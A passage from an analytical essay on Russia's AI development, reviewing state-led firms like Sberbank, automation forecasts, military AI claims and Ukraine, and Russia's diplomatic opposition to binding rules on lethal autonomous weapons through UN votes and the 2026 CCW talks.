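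Petrella and colleagues argue that Russia is unusual because state-owned firms lead its AI policy, while private companies do most of the work in the United States and China. Yandex was the obvious candidate to lead, but the Kremlin distrusted it as a private company with foreign ties. In 2019 members of parliament proposed a 20 percent limit on foreign ownership of important internet companies. They withdrew the bill after Yandex set up a foundation to represent the state's interests, with two board seats and the power to block large share sales. Yandex had not applied to draft any of the government's technology road maps. The defence conglomerate Rostec had applied, but for other technologies such as 5G and blockchain, which left a bank to lead on AI.

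According to Petrella and colleagues, state-owned firms are mostly less productive than private ones and face too little competition to innovate. They made a partial exception for Sberbank, which they expected to remain competitive, but doubted that its work would build expertise elsewhere in Russia. GigaChat has kept Sberbank competitive, as they expected. There is less evidence about whether Sberbank's work has built expertise elsewhere. T-Bank built its models on Alibaba's Qwen rather than on anything from Sberbank, but it may have had commercial reasons not to use a rival's technology.

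Kiselev traces the problem back to the courts. He helped to organise a Sberbank panel on technology in 2016, at which the American historian of science Loren Graham told the Russian hosts, "You want the milk without the cow." Graham meant that Russia had long been good at inventing things but bad at making money from them, because it had weak property rights, no political competition and no independent legal system. Kiselev thinks little has changed. Research spending as a proportion of the economy has barely moved since 2010, and shares in VK, the state-backed social media company formerly called Mail.ru Group, have lost more than 80 percent of their value in five years.

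Kiselev's best evidence is what Russian founders have done abroad. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, which signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Former employees of Tinkoff built Plata, a fast-growing digital bank in Latin America. Russia evidently did not lack able people. But these companies also escaped sanctions by leaving, and Nebius could hardly have bought the chips it needed in Moscow, so their success does not clearly support the argument about courts.

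China is a serious problem for Kiselev's broader claim that countries where a small circle holds all the power are bound to stagnate technologically. Power in China is highly concentrated, yet the country is second only to the United States in AI. China's success does not refute the narrower argument that investors will not put money into a young company if someone well connected can take it from them. Petrella and colleagues give a Russian example, the head of the private equity firm Baring Vostok, who was under house arrest on what they consider a politically motivated charge. Even Gokhberg and colleagues, whose book was part of HSE's research for the state, list among Russia's weaknesses that its jurisdiction appeals little to technology businesses.

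On this reading, the explanations are compatible, because insecure property rights kept venture capital small and state-owned firms filled the gap. Markotkin and Chernenko correctly identified this outcome but did not discuss its cause.

### The 2018 essay on automation and work

Markotkin had written about skills from the workers' side two years earlier, in an essay for RIAC that relies on other people's forecasts of how automation would affect jobs. In the best known, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation within 20 years. They estimated what machines might be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. A weaker forecast was that up to 85 percent of the occupations in demand in 2030 did not yet exist. According to the footnotes in Working Paper 44, it comes from a report by the computer company Dell.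 With about three years left, the forecast looks very unlikely to come true.

Markotkin expected automation to hit Russia harder than Western countries. Many Russians did routine, low-skilled work, and their productivity was less than half the American level. Unions were weak, and many people worked without the protection of a proper contract. Universities mostly trained engineers to keep machines running, a job he thought was at risk, rather than to design new ones. He also feared that Russia, in its hurry to catch up, would install more primitive technology than richer countries.

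He considered a tax on robots and a universal basic income, but thought them too limited for the scale of the change. Instead he called for mass retraining, reform of technical education and targeted support for the most vulnerable groups, drawing on Russia's experience with factory closures in single-industry towns.

The HSE survey shows little sign of mass redundancies so far. Only 10 percent of the organisations using AI in 2023 said it had reduced their staff, while 45 percent reported higher productivity. Staff cuts were most common in professional, scientific and technical work (18.8 percent of organisations) and in information and communications (13.4 percent), and much rarer in transport (4.9 percent) and trade (4.5 percent), which differs somewhat from the pattern Markotkin expected. Retraining has barely begun, with about 0.5 percent of employees taking any training in AI that year.

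Following Frey and Osborne, Markotkin put programmers among the workers least exposed to automation, at least in the short term. Their tasks no longer look safe, because even GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which is not among the world's strongest models, can carry out many real software repairs. The HSE figures cover whole industries and predate such models, so they cannot show whether Russian companies now employ fewer programmers. Markotkin allowed for such job losses in the longer run, when he thought machines might replace engineers, managers and even writers.

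## Military AI and the rules for autonomous weapons

Markotkin and Chernenko ranked the military among the strongest sectors of Russian AI, but they conceded that secrecy makes it hard to tell how much AI the armed forces use. International AI rankings leave out military programmes, so the two relied on public statements by officials, manufacturers and one foreign analyst. Their commentary also covers Russia's opposition to a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without a human decision.

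### The case for military strength

Defence officials had repeatedly said that the armed forces had a full range of AI-based weapons, including drones, fighter jets and underwater robots. In March 2018 Putin announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that can carry nuclear weapons and was due to enter service by 2027. Rostec acknowledged that several of its subsidiaries were working on weapons with AI. One of them, Tecmash, had been building AI into rocket artillery for several years.

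The Carnegie Endowment commentary gives the most space to drones. Russia had flown several models in Syria, and Major General Alexander Novikov, who ran drone development at the General Staff, estimated in 2018 that the army had more than 1,900 drones. In August 2019 the defence ministry released a video of the first flight of the Okhotnik, a heavy combat drone.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A pilot on the ground can fly a drone with no AI on board, so Novikov's estimate shows how many aircraft Russia had but not how many could do anything by themselves. The Okhotnik video proves only that the aircraft flew. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate, such as impressing rivals and defending budgets. The label "AI-based" is also loose enough to cover almost any modern weapon.

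In April 2020 the defence ministry issued a tender worth up to 387.8 million roubles ($5.3 million) for a research project, code-named Kashtan, on an experimental model for developing and training neural networks for a new generation of military AI systems. That is less than 0.2 percent of the cost of the civilian road map. One tender does not reveal the whole military budget, much of which is secret, but it suggests that the ministry was still paying for fairly basic research in this area in 2020.

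The only outside judgement the commentary cites is from Roger McDermott of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He believed that AI-based command systems shown at the Tsentr 2019 exercise gave Russian forces a strategic advantage over NATO by letting them make decisions faster. An exercise is a poor test of such a claim, because nobody is really trying to defeat the systems. Russia's heavy losses and setbacks in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 make his view harder to accept, though they had many causes and do not prove him wrong.

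The evidence shows that military AI was a priority, but not that the military was ahead of civilian developers, because none of it compares the two. Markotkin and Chernenko seem to have relied partly on history, since they describe military science and the defence industry as having driven Russian technology for many years. That history is a reasonable guide to rockets or submarines but a less reliable one to AI, where Sberbank and Yandex built the country's largest known computers and its best-known models. They could still be right that the military was ahead, because secrecy hides successes as well as failures.

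### AI in the war in Ukraine

The war led the Russian authorities to publish less, although it should have made their military AI easier to judge. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, drew on Russian-language media, official documents and the writings of Russian officers and military academics for *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. He still found it difficult to estimate whether the defence ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. The war had often shown that Russian forces could do much less than Russia claimed, and he expected the same to be true of AI.

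Bendett is more confident about what Russia is developing. The military is focusing mainly on drones that use AI for reconnaissance and command, and on software that sorts data and helps commanders decide. It is also adding AI to some ground robots and to loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. He thinks Russia is also likely to use AI in managing its nuclear forces. These findings describe programmes and intentions, so they don't show how well any of the systems work in battle.

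Two official plans guide Russia's work on military AI. A secret programme for military robots dates from 2014 and was to run through 2025. In July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The concept became public at the United Nations (UN) in March 2023.

According to Bendett, the government responded to its difficulties in Ukraine by centralising AI development and forcing the military and civilian sectors to cooperate more. This implies that the armed forces needed something civilian developers had, which weakens the claim that the military leads the rest of Russian AI. Sanctions on chips and other technology add to Russia's difficulties. Bendett expected Russia to lag behind the United States and China in the near to medium term, but he did not think this made it harmless. A government that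 feels it is falling behind may take greater risks in how it uses AI.

Some of his doubts may be out of date after two more years of drone warfare. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts still knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. In the same report, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield. Both statements can be true, because a weapon may choose its own targets and those targets may not be people. Neither statement is specifically about Russia, so they do not show whether Russian forces have used such weapons.

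### Russia's argument against new rules

In 2020 Russia called it premature to discuss limits on military AI, saying that countries had not agreed on what the terms meant and that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) did not yet exist. But without an agreed definition, it is hard to be sure that such weapons do not exist. Russia accepted that people should keep a "due level" of control over them, but wanted each state to choose the form of control.

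Markotkin and Chernenko attributed this position mainly to Russia's interests. Russia saw itself as a leader in AI and robotics, and its diplomats were lobbying for the domestic defence industry. They said other countries with successful programmes, including the United States, Israel and Britain, held similar views. At the time, thirty countries wanted restrictions.

Later Russian statements still oppose new restrictions but change some of the reasoning. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) argues that existing international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, already fully applies to LAWS and needs no updating. It also says such weapons could be more effective than human operators and make fewer mistakes. A year later Konstantin Vorontsov, in his *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation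 of the Russian Federation* (2025), told a UN committee that there were "no convincing grounds" for additional restrictions and that he still wanted an agreed definition first. Neither statement repeats the claim that the weapons do not exist.

Vorontsov called human control an important limitation, but said that direct control "should not be the only option". This position allows more autonomy than the Russian military currently seems to need. According to CNAS's *Russian Military Debates AI Development and Use* (2023), the defence ministry's guiding approach was to keep a human in the loop. Bendett found the same approach for the near term, but also found that Russian military writers expect machines to eventually replace people in military operations. Russia's diplomats are probably trying to keep that option open.

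The states that want restrictions fear that autonomous weapons will lead to an arms race and miscalculation, lower the threshold for starting wars, and spread to armed groups. A 2025 UN resolution lists these concerns, as quoted in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In response to the argument that restrictions are premature, the ICRC points out that countries banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. It argues that autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once many armies have them.

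The ban on blinding lasers shows that an early ban is possible, but they were an easier case. They were a narrow type of weapon that armies could do without, whereas autonomy can be added to many weapons that armies already want. Russia's claim about accuracy is reasonable, because a machine might well make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. But Vorontsov offered no evidence for it, and accuracy does not address the fears about arms races and escalation. Existing law also does not specify how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon, so there is no common minimum if each state decides for itself.

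### Votes at the United Nations

Russia voted against the UN resolutions on LAWS in both 2023 and 2024. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). China, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine abstained, while the United States and Britain neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. By then, Markotkin and Chernenko's remark that Russia behaved like most other producers no longer fitted very well.

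It fitted better a year later, because American policy had changed. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor, which it said could lead to a global system of control over AI. Russia and the United States also opposed a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The table gives the votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, except for the last row, which gives the final vote recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

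| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Against |
| Military AI in general, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |
| LAWS, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Probably against |

The last entry is inferred from Vorontsov's speech five weeks earlier. The resolutions are not binding, and Russia objected to them partly because they opened a second set of talks in New York. It wanted to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. A group of government experts had been discussing LAWS there since 2017. Russia's stated reason was that this group includes all the main countries developing the technology, and a treaty without them would indeed leave many of the relevant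 weapons unrestricted. But the convention decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto.

### The 2026 talks

The expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The next step was the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

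Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. A year earlier, Russia (2025) had declared its "unwavering commitment" to the convention. This time it blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

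The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty. A majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority dropped the word "protocol" and then the commitment to a binding result. By two o'clock on the last night, the text called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

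The final text calls for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and leaves open whether it will be binding. Løvold's account of closed meetings is partly second-hand, but other reports support its main points. Reuters also reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, confirmed that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

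Russia did compromise by accepting a two-year period, after opposing "artificial deadlines" in 2024. Thoeni expects the new talks to work out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate, although the wording that would have required this was removed. Russia may have conceded little, since it can veto any result.

Some observers want the supporters of a treaty to leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere. Countries agreed the bans on cluster bombs and anti-personnel mines in separate treaties outside the convention, although Markotkin and Chernenko wrote that discussions like those of the expert group had led to them. Russia has joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a standard for its members but would not bind Russia.

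### AI ethics at UNESCO

Russia was more cooperative on civilian ethics. In March 2020 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, set up an expert group to draft global recommendations on the ethics of AI. The group included Maxim Fedorov, a professor at Skoltech, who called for a move "from polarity to international cooperation". Markotkin and Chernenko took this as a sign that Russia supported common rules in general. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, but it is voluntary, so Russia could support it without accepting any limit on its weapons.
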